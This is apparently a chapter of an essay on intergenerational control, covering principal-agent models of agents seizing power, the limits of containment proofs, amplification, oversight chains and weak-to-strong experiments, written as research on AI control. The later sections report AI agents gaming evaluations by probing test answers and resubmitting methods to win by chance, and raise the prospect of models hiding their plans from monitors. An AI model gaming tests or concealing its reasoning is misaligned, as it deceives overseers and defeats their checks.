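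The four kinds of successor differ fairly clearly in how far biology keeps their motivations within the human range. Children stay within it, and enhanced people mostly do unless someone edits the genes that matter for motivation. An em (an emulated human brain) starts within it but could gradually leave. An artificial mind might start outside it, or start nearby with nothing to keep it there. Hanson is right that rapid drift would be a problem with any of them. Even if people aligned the first AI systems, later ones could drift away within a few years.

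The difference between human and artificial descendants matters most for the fear of violence. Human generations have often had the power to kill their elderly parents but have rarely wanted to, even when they rejected their parents' beliefs. Hanson wrote in 2023 that anyone who thinks AI is much less aligned than humans must also think that human descendants are much less likely to kill earlier generations, even if culture changes far faster than it does now, and he asked his readers how sure they were of that. Most could reasonably be fairly sure, because children usually love the people who raised them, and that affection has survived many changes of religion and government. Nobody yet knows how to give an artificial mind an equally durable reason not to kill the people who made it.

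## Whether a weaker party can direct a stronger one

Successors with very different values might still do what an earlier generation wanted if that generation could reward, punish or dismiss them. Weaker parties do sometimes direct stronger ones. Investors who know no engineering employ thousands of engineers, and a newborn can get its parents to wake at night to care for it. Whether humans could direct far more capable successors depends on what makes such arrangements work, and on whether those conditions would last as the capability gap grew.

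### The price of an agent nobody can watch

Economists study delegation with the principal-agent model, in which a principal gives a task to an agent that has its own interests and knows things the principal doesn't. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the model to AI and describes its two standard forms. In moral hazard, the agent's actions are hidden, as when an employer can't tell whether an employee is working hard. In adverse selection, the agent's type is hidden, as when an employer can't tell before hiring whether an applicant is honest.

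Suppose that an agent's work produces either something worth 100 or nothing. The chance of success is 0.8 if the agent makes an effort and 0.5 if it doesn't, and the effort costs the agent 6. The principal sees the output but not the effort, and cannot fine the agent for a failure. A flat wage would not induce any effort, because the agent would get it either way. The principal therefore offers a bonus *b* for success, and the agent makes the effort if

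0.8*b* − 6 ≥ 0.5*b*.

The smallest bonus that satisfies this is 20. The agent's expected pay is then 0.8 × 20 = 16, but the effort costs it only 6. Economists call the extra 10 an agency rent. The principal keeps 80 − 16 = 64 on average. That is more than the 50 it would get from an idle, unpaid agent, but less than the 74 it could keep if it saw the effort and paid exactly 6 for it.

The rent exists because the effort is hidden and the principal can't impose fines. If the principal could pay 10 for a success and charge 10 for a failure, a hard-working agent's expected pay would be 8 − 2 = 6, and the rent would disappear. Inspection can also remove the rent. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the principals are customers who pay for AI services without seeing which model the provider used. When customers can afford an inspection that reveals the model, the provider's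 rent falls towards zero. This works only if the customers understand what the inspection reveals.

A more capable agent does not necessarily earn a larger rent. If the effort cost it 3 instead of 6, the smallest bonus would fall to 10 and the rent to 5. If the output and the cost of effort both doubled, the rent would also double, so the principal and the agent would keep the same shares. The principal is also guaranteed a minimum, because the worst an unpaid agent can do is stay idle.

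### An agent that can take everything

That guarantee disappears if the agent can attack the principal. Suppose that the agent also looks after an asset worth 1,000 and could try to seize it. The law doesn't punish bad luck, but it does punish attempted theft, at a cost to the agent of 200. If the attempt succeeds with probability *q*, it is worth

1,000*q* − 200(1 − *q*) = 1,200*q* − 200

to the agent. Loyal service is worth 10, so an agent that cares only about its own gain stays loyal only while *q* is below 210/1,200, or 17.5 per cent.

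| Agent's chance of success | Expected gain from trying, if the penalty is 200 | Penalty needed to keep it loyal for a rent of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | −80 | 100 |
| 17.5 per cent | 10 | 200 |
| 50 per cent | 400 | 980 |
| 90 per cent | 880 | 8,900 |
| 99 per cent | 988 | 98,000 |

If the agent had an even chance of success, the principal would have to offer a rent of 400, which is five times the average value of the agent's work. The principal could raise the penalty instead, but the necessary penalty grows very quickly, and an agent that is hard to catch is probably hard to punish too. If nobody could punish the agent, it would stay loyal only while its chance of success was below 1 per cent.

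The prospect of future work helps keep an agent loyal. An agent that expected twenty more such jobs would lose rents of 200 by turning on its principal, and would stay loyal as long as *q* was below about 33 per cent. But rents stay modest only while somebody can enforce the contract. An agent's ability does the principal little harm, and often some good, if it only affects how well the agent works, but it does great harm if it also raises *q*.

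Enforcement has to cover more than theft, because nobody can write a contract that provides for every situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) point out that courts, customs and the disapproval of others fill the gaps in human contracts. They distinguish weakly strategic AI systems, which pursue the reward their designers specified even if it differs from what the designers wanted, from strongly strategic ones, which might also rewrite their own reward, alter their hardware or manipulate people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider the lessons of contract theory more speculative for strongly strategic systems. One lesson is that designers who later discovered a better goal might have to compensate the system for giving up its old one, on terms set by the original arrangement. Another is that agents may gather less information if they expect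 to be overruled, so a principal who can overrule them may learn less from them.

### Whether cleverer agents are worse agents

Hanson used this theory to argue against Paul Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). Christiano had described a gradual catastrophe in two parts. In the first, AI makes society much better at pursuing easily measured goals, such as raising profits or reducing complaints to the police, and these goals drift away from what people care about. In the second, some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake, until many of them fail together and humans permanently lose control. Hanson took this to mean that as agents became more capable, agency problems would grow so much that their principals would end up far worse off than before.

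Hanson found no support in the economics of agency for the idea that smarter agents are harder to control. If people do twice as much through agents, he wrote, they plausibly lose about twice as much to agency problems and still gain overall. Economists have found that agency problems are worse when more is hidden, when outcomes depend more on luck, when each agent is harder to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents are more troublesome, all else equal. They usually model agents as perfectly rational, and generally find that the rents agents earn are limited. Hanson imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, choosing people to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable managers.

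The worked example supports Hanson's argument as long as managers can only work or shirk. But much of the argument depends on the condition "all else equal." A more capable agent usually knows more that its principal doesn't, and may be harder to replace. Agents that are copies of one AI system may also coordinate easily. Hanson's own list therefore gives some reason to expect trouble from very capable agents, even if capability does no harm by itself.

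Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, replied that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, and that economists mostly study situations where they can't. Edward V of England was twelve when he inherited the throne in 1483. Within three months his uncle and official protector had taken the throne as Richard III, and Edward was never seen again. In seventeenth-century Siam, King Athitayawong was about ten when his chief minister deposed him after a reign of 36 days.

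These cases show that Hanson's child could lose everything, but not how often such children do. Other regents have behaved well. The Duke of Orléans governed France for Louis XV, who became king at five, and would have had a strong claim to the throne if the boy had died. He handed over power in 1723, when Louis came of age. Adult rulers also fall to their advisers, so the useful comparison is whether children fall more often, which neither side checked. Child rulers also become more capable every year and so close the gap with their regents, an advantage that people facing AI would lack.

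Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked several economists what principal-agent theory implies about AI risk. They searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and found only two. Economists seldom need such models because they usually study firms dealing with less sophisticated workers or customers. Carlier and Davidson also found that small changes in the assumptions of principal-agent models can completely change the best contract, so results from one setting may not hold in another. Most models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it would be easy to write a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards a disastrous action, but that economists give this little attention because the conclusion follows so directly from the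 assumption.

Hanson replied that every theory rests on assumptions, and that real principals are unaware of many things their agents could do. If leaving out this unawareness made the models fail, he argued, economists would have had good reason to include it. He thought that anyone who considered AI radically different should have to show it. This is a fair demand where the economic evidence is relevant, but that evidence comes almost entirely from countries where the police are stronger than the agents, so it can't show what happens when *q* is high.

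Carlier and Davidson also think people would promptly stop using AI systems that they could not hold to contracts. One reader doubted this because people might accept small losses for large benefits until a rare disaster occurred. The systems might also become so useful that people would lose too much by stopping.

Christiano's reply to Carlier and Davidson matters most for control between generations. He had not meant that rents would be unusually large. He expected AI to make humans richer in absolute terms unless the two came into conflict, just as China's growth has made Americans richer. But ordinary rents would make AI systems rich too, and humans care about their share of influence over the future as well as their wealth. In the worked example, each job creates 74 after the cost of effort, and the agent keeps 10. If agents saved their rents and principals spent everything they earned,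 agents would eventually own most of the wealth without breaking any contracts.

Hanson had mentioned this possibility himself, as a familiar worry separate from Christiano's. It closely resembles his account of how each generation retires in comfort and loses control of the world. He may therefore be right that capable agents would make their principals richer, but the principals could still lose strong control.

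Newer formal work has not filled the gap that Carlier and Davidson found. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal and the agent hold different beliefs about how the world works, and the principal offers contracts partly to discover what the agent believes. However, the principal's beliefs are correct and the agent's are mistaken, which would usually be reversed with far more capable successors. Rauba and colleagues treat AI systems as agents that may have hidden aims. They classify the danger as moral hazard if a system acts on those aims once people are using it, and as adverse selection if people choose the system without knowing its aims. They propose borrowing remedies from economics, such as rewards and audits, but leave their design to later research.

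In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2026) doubts that such remedies would transfer easily to AI systems, which don't necessarily care about money, prison or reputation. Designers could give them a financial interest, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to manage. Monitoring is also difficult, because people often hire an agent for a skill they lack, and without that skill they can't judge the work. They could have other AI systems judge it, but then someone would have to direct those systems too.

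An agent that doesn't want money isn't tempted by the asset worth 1,000 either. An AI system with no aims beyond its task would earn no rents and have no reason to take over. It might still do damage by mistake, and Kolt thinks incompetence is often the larger problem with AI agents. Children, genetically enhanced people and ems would certainly have interests of their own, so the principal-agent model applies directly to them, and their chance of getting away with a seizure would matter.

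### Babies, shareholders and voters

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that a baby controlling its mother is the only case we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He wants developers to build something like a maternal instinct into AI systems, as Harrison Dupré reports in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*. Egan (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI* that Hinton said a year later that people would not keep control of these systems simply by outthinking them.

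A baby's power over its parents comes entirely from their motives. A baby can't pay, punish or dismiss anyone, but most parents find its crying very hard to ignore. Evolution produced this response over millions of years, because parents who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. The baby did nothing to create this bond, so the example shows that such a bond can exist, but not how a weaker party could create one.

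Hinton has considered what would happen if an AI system could rewrite its own code. In a talk reported by ABC Color in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre que cuida de su bebé indefenso?* (2026), he said that a tired mother may want to sleep while her baby cries, but would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. An AI that cared about people in this way would protect its own concern for them. This reasoning is sound if the AI has that concern to begin with and directs it at the right things. Nobody knows how to ensure either. When Hinton presented the idea in Toronto, he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*.

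Harrison Dupré objects that the maternal instinct is partly a myth. Many mothers feel no immediate bond with their babies, and the attachment often grows with time and care. Hinton himself mentioned that social pressure also makes mothers look after their children. A learned attachment can be as strong as an innate one, so the objection is less damaging than it sounds. But it suggests that the bond has several causes, which would make it harder to copy.

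A more serious limitation is how little babies control. They affect when their parents sleep, but the parents choose the home, the language, the religion and nearly everything else, and often overrule the child for its own good. People in the baby's position might be safe and well cared for without having any say over the future. Hinton's example also reverses the usual order of generations, since the weaker party is the successor. Adult children caring for elderly parents would be a closer comparison. Many do so devotedly, but they have a weaker evolved drive to provide this care, and they seldom let their parents run their lives.

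Shareholders use different methods to direct managers, who know far more about the firm and control its money from day to day. Kolt lists ways owners keep track of managers, including audits, meetings and reporting requirements. Owners can also tie managers' pay to the firm's results, vote out the board or sell their shares. These methods all depend on a state stronger than any manager. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, shareholders lost almost everything, and public prosecutors sent executives to prison. In Russia in the 1990s, shareholders had many of the same rights on paper but could not rely on the courts, and managers and dominant owners often moved valuable assets into companies of their own.

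Democracy is a poor example of a weak party directing a strong one, because voters are collectively very strong, even though the state could easily overpower any one of them. A state is made of people, and it needs the population's taxes, labour and soldiers. A president who ignored an election result would need thousands of officers and officials to obey, and each of them would have to guess what the others would do. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that citizens can restrain a ruler if they agree on what counts as a violation and will resist it together. Elections and constitutions help them agree. Successors who could do all the work and fighting themselves would not need earlier generations the way a state needs its population.

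### Guards who took over

Rulers have long faced a similar problem with their armies, because soldiers strong enough to defend a ruler are often strong enough to overthrow him. Several Islamic dynasties tried to solve this with slave soldiers, or Mamluks, whom they bought as boys from distant peoples. The boys had no family or allies nearby, so they depended on their master. He had them converted to Islam, educated and trained, and usually freed them when they were ready to serve. Few rulers have had so much influence over how their agents were raised.

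The danger that slave soldiers would turn on their rulers was already well known when Sultan al-Salih Ayyub of Egypt built up a large Mamluk force in the 1240s. Turkish slave soldiers in Iraq had murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861 and helped bring down three more caliphs over the next nine years. Al-Salih's Mamluks served him well. He died in 1249, during a French crusade against Egypt, and his son Turanshah succeeded him. In the spring of 1250 the Egyptians destroyed the crusading army and captured the French king. About a month later the Mamluks killed Turanshah, who had begun giving important posts to his own followers. These Mamluks and their successors ruled Egypt until 1517.

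The Mamluks' loyalty seems to have been to the man who had raised and rewarded them, and it did not pass to his heir. This is a serious problem for any generation that hopes to leave obedient agents to its descendants. The Mamluks generally kept their own sons out of the elite regiments and continued to buy and train foreign boys to replace themselves. These recruits regularly fought one another for the throne. Careful selection and training produced capable soldiers for more than 250 years but did not make them reliably obedient.

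Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev's *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) helps explain the timing of the murder. Their model shows that a strong foreign enemy can make a coup less likely, because an army that overthrows its ruler must then face the enemy itself, which makes power less attractive to seize. People used to assume that strong enemies make coups more likely, because they force a ruler to build a stronger army.

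Suppose, in the earlier example, that an agent who seized the asset worth 1,000 would have only an even chance of keeping it from an outside enemy. The prize is then worth 500 on average. With the same penalty and rent, the agent stays loyal unless the chance of a successful seizure exceeds 30 per cent, up from 17.5 per cent without the enemy. The agent loses this extra reason for loyalty once the enemy is gone. The crusaders' defeat removed this kind of threat a month before Turanshah's death.

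In the model, coups happen when the ruler and the army disagree about how serious the threat is. A ruler who thinks the threat is serious may trust an army that no longer feels threatened. Less capable principals would be especially likely to make this mistake, because they would depend on their agents for information about the threat. A single AI system might still need human allies against its rivals, but a generation of successors would have no outside enemy to keep it loyal.

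### The proof that superintelligence cannot be contained

A mathematical argument seems to make these comparisons unnecessary. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) claim to show that strictly containing a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more intelligent than the most gifted humans, is impossible in principle. Their proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that the halting problem is unsolvable, which means that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

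Suppose a perfect harm checker could determine, for any program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, one could write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, which is harmless in itself, and then does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful step only if *T* stops, so the checker's answer would reveal whether *T* stops. Since this works for every *T* and *I*, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible, so no perfect harm checker can exist.

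The proof is correct, but it rules out only a single test that works for every possible program, which is much less than the title suggests. Fox (2024) stresses in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem, the general theorem behind such results, leaves open whether someone can establish the facts about a particular program. For example, anyone can see that a program which prints one word and then stops will stop. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as any program of their size can before stopping. In 2016 the case of machines with five states was still open because nobody had managed to analyze a few dozen of them. An online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem remains unsolvable.

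The definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires a control strategy to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act at all other times. A checker that sometimes stopped harmless actions would fail this standard, but most people would be glad to have it. Programmers already use tools that reject some correct programs to exclude certain kinds of error. A cautious checker might reject so much that the system was hardly worth having, but how much it would have to reject is a practical question that we can't work out from the halting problem.

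More importantly for control between generations, the proof doesn't depend on the capability gap. It holds however unintelligent the program and however intelligent the checker. The same reasoning would show that a superintelligence couldn't perfectly check every program written by a schoolchild. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that this confidence would extend to superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it rests on what a superintelligence could do and what goals it might have, which the proof doesn't address.

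Designers can also avoid the problem by choosing what to build. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) agree that nobody can test every possible AI system, but show how to construct systems that come with guarantees. If every part is proven to have a property, and the parts are combined in ways that preserve it, the whole system has that property too. They also propose that every system should be certain to stop after a limited number of steps. If its inputs have a fixed length, someone could then in principle check them all. This is impossible in practice, because an input of only 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A design that takes less computation passes each output through a judge and replaces anything the judge rejects with a harmless answer.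 This guarantees only that the judge accepts every output, so somebody still has to write a judge that recognises harm, which may be the hardest part if the system is much more capable than its makers.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that such guarantees don't extend to systems that change themselves. He accepts that someone could in principle check one fixed, finite system, though it might take impossibly long. But he proves that no general procedure can determine whether a safe system will stay safe after its next modification. He adds that a supervisor able to check a fully general system would itself be a general system that needed checking, and so would its own supervisor.

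This result comes closer to the problem of generations, because successors will produce successors of their own, but it still concerns procedures that must work in every case. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that results of this kind describe the worst case and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Großmann takes them as a reason to doubt general guarantees, and they can't support much more than that.

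Parents have no proof that their children will be harmless, and shareholders have no such proof about their managers, so they rely on evidence, affection or law enforcement. A generation that wanted more certainty could allow its AI systems to make only changes that came with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita considers this a real sacrifice of generality, and it would probably slow the systems down, perhaps a great deal. Some people might accept these limits, but they would need a way to stop others from building systems without them.

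## Handing control down from one generation to the next

A small capability gap is easier to manage than a large one, because an agent only slightly more capable than its overseer has little chance of getting away with a betrayal. One proposal is therefore for people to control only successors slightly more capable than themselves. Those successors would control slightly more capable ones, and so on, until the chain reached minds that no human could have supervised directly.

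Large organisations already pass control down a chain. A president who couldn't lead a platoon can command an army through generals, colonels and captains. But generals are not much cleverer than presidents, and a president can dismiss them or ask someone else what is going on. In the proposed chain of generations, humans might understand the second link and perhaps the third, but by the fiftieth they would depend on the generations in between to tell them what was happening.

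The proposal could apply to any kind of successor. Parents who could select genes might have slightly abler children, who would later do the same. An em could make a slightly improved copy of itself, and check that the copy still wanted the same things before handing over control. AI researchers have developed the idea furthest. In 2022 Jan Leike argued that people need only one system that is aligned enough, and capable enough, to help align the systems that follow it, rather than a solution to alignment for every future system.

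### Amplification

Paul Christiano calls his version of the chain amplification. It addresses tasks that no single person can do or judge well, such as designing a transit system or setting economic policy. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a cycle that works roughly like this:

1. A person takes a hard question and splits it into easier subquestions.
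2. Copies of the current AI system answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The AI system learns to give the combined answer directly, without the person or the other copies.
5. The person starts again with copies of the improved system, which can handle harder subquestions.

At the start the AI system answers at random, so the person does all the work. The system soon learns the person's simplest answers. The person then uses those to build slightly better answers, which the system learns in turn, so the answers it learns from stay slightly better than its own. If each question splits into ten, after six rounds one answer draws on the equivalent of a million small pieces of human judgement. Christiano and colleagues hope the final system will approximate an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

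In amplification, the system's only standard for a good answer is how the person splits questions and weighs the replies. The system therefore has to learn the person's goals as it becomes more capable, which is why amplification is a proposal about control as well as capability.

Christiano and his co-authors tried the method on five small computational puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The system learned to solve them almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a puzzle, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program, rather than a person, broke up the puzzles, so the experiments couldn't show whether people can break up real problems. Some problems may be impossible to break up this way. For example, a hundred thousand people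 who each spent fifteen minutes on a small piece of physics might never discover general relativity.

The person's role also shrinks quickly. Even in these experiments, a second model learned to imitate how the person split questions, then produced the training data. The researchers suggest that a very sophisticated system might eventually choose the subquestions itself. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a variant with an extra safeguard, in which the person also inspects the new system whenever it changes, with help from copies of the current system.

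### Passing on obedience or passing on values

In a chain of obedience, each generation does what humans tell it to do and makes sure the next generation will too. In a chain of values, each generation wants what the people at the start wanted and builds a successor that wants the same. If those people change their minds, later generations in a chain of obedience will follow their new wishes, while those in a chain of values will keep pursuing the original ones.

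In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo prefer obedient AI systems, which try to do only what a particular person intends, within the tasks that person has given them, and have no lasting goals of their own. A system aligned with someone's deeper values might decide that it understood those values better than the person did, and then hide information or disobey. Their "principle of deference" is that designers should be wary of building systems that do things they have been explicitly told not to do. An obedient system could still refuse to do something illegal or unethical, but it would not stop its users from making a series of bad choices. Tallinn and Ngo accept this drawback in order to keep the boundary clear.

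OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is a current example of what developers ask of the first generation in a chain of models. OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and that the others are minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* explains that models must also support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, and must report signs that this oversight has failed. They may warn users about a mistake, but must not treat a "prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision. This is close to obedience, with some limits. OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the document.

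One of the rules bears directly on the second link, because it forbids a model to get round a restriction by delegating the work. Under another, a later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same level of authority. Obedient systems would therefore serve whoever held authority at the time, and a century from now that would be none of today's users or managers, so the rule would thwart any generation that hoped to keep control after its death. thezvi would like users to be able to bind themselves with rules that are harder to override, but a generation that wanted strong control would need something far more rigid.

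Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue more, so it is closer to a chain of values. Errors are harder to notice in that kind of chain, because two sets of values can agree for years before a situation reveals that they differ. Disobedience is easier to notice, at least when the system isn't hiding it. But obedience may not pass to the heirs of the people who first gave the orders, as with the Mamluks.

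### How errors build up

Suppose each handover has a 99 per cent chance of success, failures are independent, and an unfaithful generation never produces a faithful one. The chance that control survives *n* handovers is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 per cent after 100 handovers. If checks catch and repair nine in ten failures, one handover in a thousand fails, and the chance after 100 handovers rises to 90 per cent.

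| Chance that each handover succeeds | Intact after 10 | Intact after 100 | Intact after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent | 0.003 per cent | practically none |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.004 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

A hundred human generations take about 2,500 years. AI companies now release new models every few months. At one release every three months, a hundred releases would take 25 years, though not every release should count as a generation.

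The economist Oliver Williamson used similar arithmetic in 1967 to explain why firms can't grow without limit. If managers at each level carry out only part of what the level above intended, the losses compound. When 90 per cent of the intention survives each handover, only 59 per cent is left after five handovers.

Failures in a real chain would probably not be independent. If every handover used the same method, a single flaw in it could ruin them all. If the chance of such a flaw were 1 per cent and nothing else could cause a failure, 99 per cent of chains would survive, however long they were. Shared errors do more harm in the checks on handovers. With a 1 per cent chance of failure at each handover, two independent checks that each caught nine failures in ten would together catch 99 in 100, and 99 per cent of chains would survive 100 handovers. If both checks missed the same failures,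 the second would add nothing, and 90 per cent of chains would survive.

A link that has failed unnoticed also checks the next one, so it can approve a successor that shares its aims and report to the humans that all is well. The formula already counts such a chain as lost, but it leaves out repair. If someone outside the chain could inspect every link, and had a 50 per cent chance of replacing an unfaithful one before the next handover, about 98 per cent of links would be faithful at any given time, however long the chain. If the chance of repair fell to 1 per cent, the share of faithful links would eventually fall to half. Humans could inspect and replace the early links, but would get worse at it as the links became more capable.

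The failure rate could also change from one handover to the next. Christiano has argued that a willingness to accept correction tends to reinforce itself, because a system that aims to keep people in control will look for its own flaws and try not to pass them on. If the first handover had a 1 per cent chance of failing and each later one was 5 per cent less likely to fail than the one before, about 82 per cent of chains would never fail. If each was instead 5 per cent more likely to fail, because more capable systems are harder to check, practically no chain would survive 100 handovers. The direction of this trend matters more than the starting rate, and nobody has measured it over more than one or two handovers.

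Values might also shift slightly at every handover, rather than surviving intact or being lost outright. After a hundred small shifts in random directions, values would typically end up about ten shifts from where they began, because the shifts partly cancel, but a hundred shifts in the same direction would leave them a hundred away. Each generation could limit this drift by comparing its successor's values with whatever record exists of the original humans' values, as well as with its own. Religions have used sacred texts as a fixed reference of this kind.

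### Trusting a successor that reasons better

An agent could avoid these errors if it could prove that a successor was safe before building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to this in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", which approve successors built on the same plan as themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

A parent agent that acts only when it has proved, in a formal mathematical system *T*, that the action is safe might want to build a child that follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster. The parent can't check all the child's actions in advance, because if it could work them all out, it wouldn't need the child. It has to argue in general terms that the child will act only on a proof in *T*, that whatever *T* proves is true, and that the child's actions will therefore be safe.

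The parent cannot justify the claim that whatever *T* proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a system like *T* can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true" for some statement *S*, it can also prove *S*. So if *T* is consistent, it cannot prove this conditional for any statement it cannot prove. The parent would have to establish the safety of each action separately instead of leaving that work to the child.

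A parent could trust a child that reasons in *T* if the parent reasoned in a stronger system, made by adding to *T* the assumption that *T* is reliable. But that child could trust only a grandchild with a still weaker system. A chain of 100 such agents would have to start with about 100 nested assumptions and lose one at each handover. Later agents could be faster, but they would have fewer and fewer grounds for trusting their successors, whereas the proposal requires successors that reason more powerfully than their makers.

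Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2015) named the wider problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who pointed out how hard it is to predict what a much smarter mind will do. An agent has to judge such a successor by abstract reasoning about how it makes decisions. The partial solutions they discussed all had drawbacks. In some, an agent with an important task could always justify leaving it to its successor, which could do the same, so the task never got done.

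Later work replaced proof with probability. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It learns to trust its own future probabilities. On the assumption that it will later assign a claim a probability of at least 90 per cent, it assigns the claim roughly 90 per cent or more now. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the trust falls short of certainty. But the procedure is far too slow for practical use, and trusting one's own later judgments is easier than trusting a successor with a different design and perhaps different goals.

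The obstacle is therefore serious only for agents that insist on proof, and parents and AI companies do not insist on it. An agent that accepts good evidence can approve a more capable successor, but it will sometimes be wrong, and its errors will compound as described above.

### Experiments with weak supervisors

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, tested a single step from one generation to the next. A small language model stood in for humans and a large one for their successor. The small model learned a task and labelled new examples, and the large model was then trained on those labels, mistakes included. The researchers compared the large model's score with the small model's score and with the score the large model would get if trained on correct answers. If those two scores were 60 and 90, a score of 75 would recover half the gap.

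When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it outdid its teacher on language tasks, typically recovering about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers encouraged it to stick to its own confident answers. But the student usually recovered only about 10 per cent when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to passing on human judgement. Burns and colleagues also built a short chain, with models of intermediate size between the teacher and the final student. This helped with chess puzzles, where a single large jump did badly, but only slightly with language tasks and not at all with preferences.

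In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues later gave the same research problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine Claude agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000. These experiments used very small models. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, they could not distinguish the improvement from noise. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether their score went up.

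A more recent experiment came closer to a real handover. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 training examples. Across ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and power seeking, it closed 65 per cent of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect one. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, closes 72 per cent of the same gap.

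This is the best evidence so far that a weaker system can improve a stronger one's behaviour, but the two models were very close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index. Sonnet 5 was also working to raise the same score that the researchers used to judge the result, and they didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. More capable successors may fail in new ways, and Chen and colleagues point out that automated researchers have nothing to work towards when no test exists for a failure. Even so, Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly, once Claude is better at this research than the best humans.

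The weaker systems need supervision too. In the main part of the study, where Opus 4.8 agents worked on smaller models, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheats resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and none of the results the researchers reported came from cheating. The cheating was easier to catch because the agents still tended to reveal their plans in their written reasoning, which future models may not do.

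*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often every guard in a chain of AI systems would succeed. The researchers set language models against one another in four games, in which a guard had to detect or contain an opponent. In one game the opponent hid flaws in computer code, and in another it played an AI system trying to escape from a company. The researchers rated ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. They then calculated the whole chain's chance of success, assuming that each guard that succeeded made its opponent trustworthy enough to guard the next. At a total gap of 400 points, the chain would succeed between 9.4 and 51.7 per cent of the time, depending on the game, and less often at larger gaps. Because these were games, the exact figures may not carry over to real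 systems, but they are far below the success rate anyone would accept from an aircraft or a reactor.

Their formula also shows when extra links help. The next table applies it to invented numbers. In this example, a guard beats an opponent of equal general ability 99 times in 100, and each 400 points of ability the opponent has over the guard multiply its odds of winning by ten.

| Number of steps | Whole chain succeeds, gap of 400 | Whole chain succeeds, gap of 2,000 |
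|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 2 | 94 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 5 | 92 per cent | 62 per cent |
| 10 | 88 per cent | 73 per cent |
| 20 | 80 per cent | 70 per cent |

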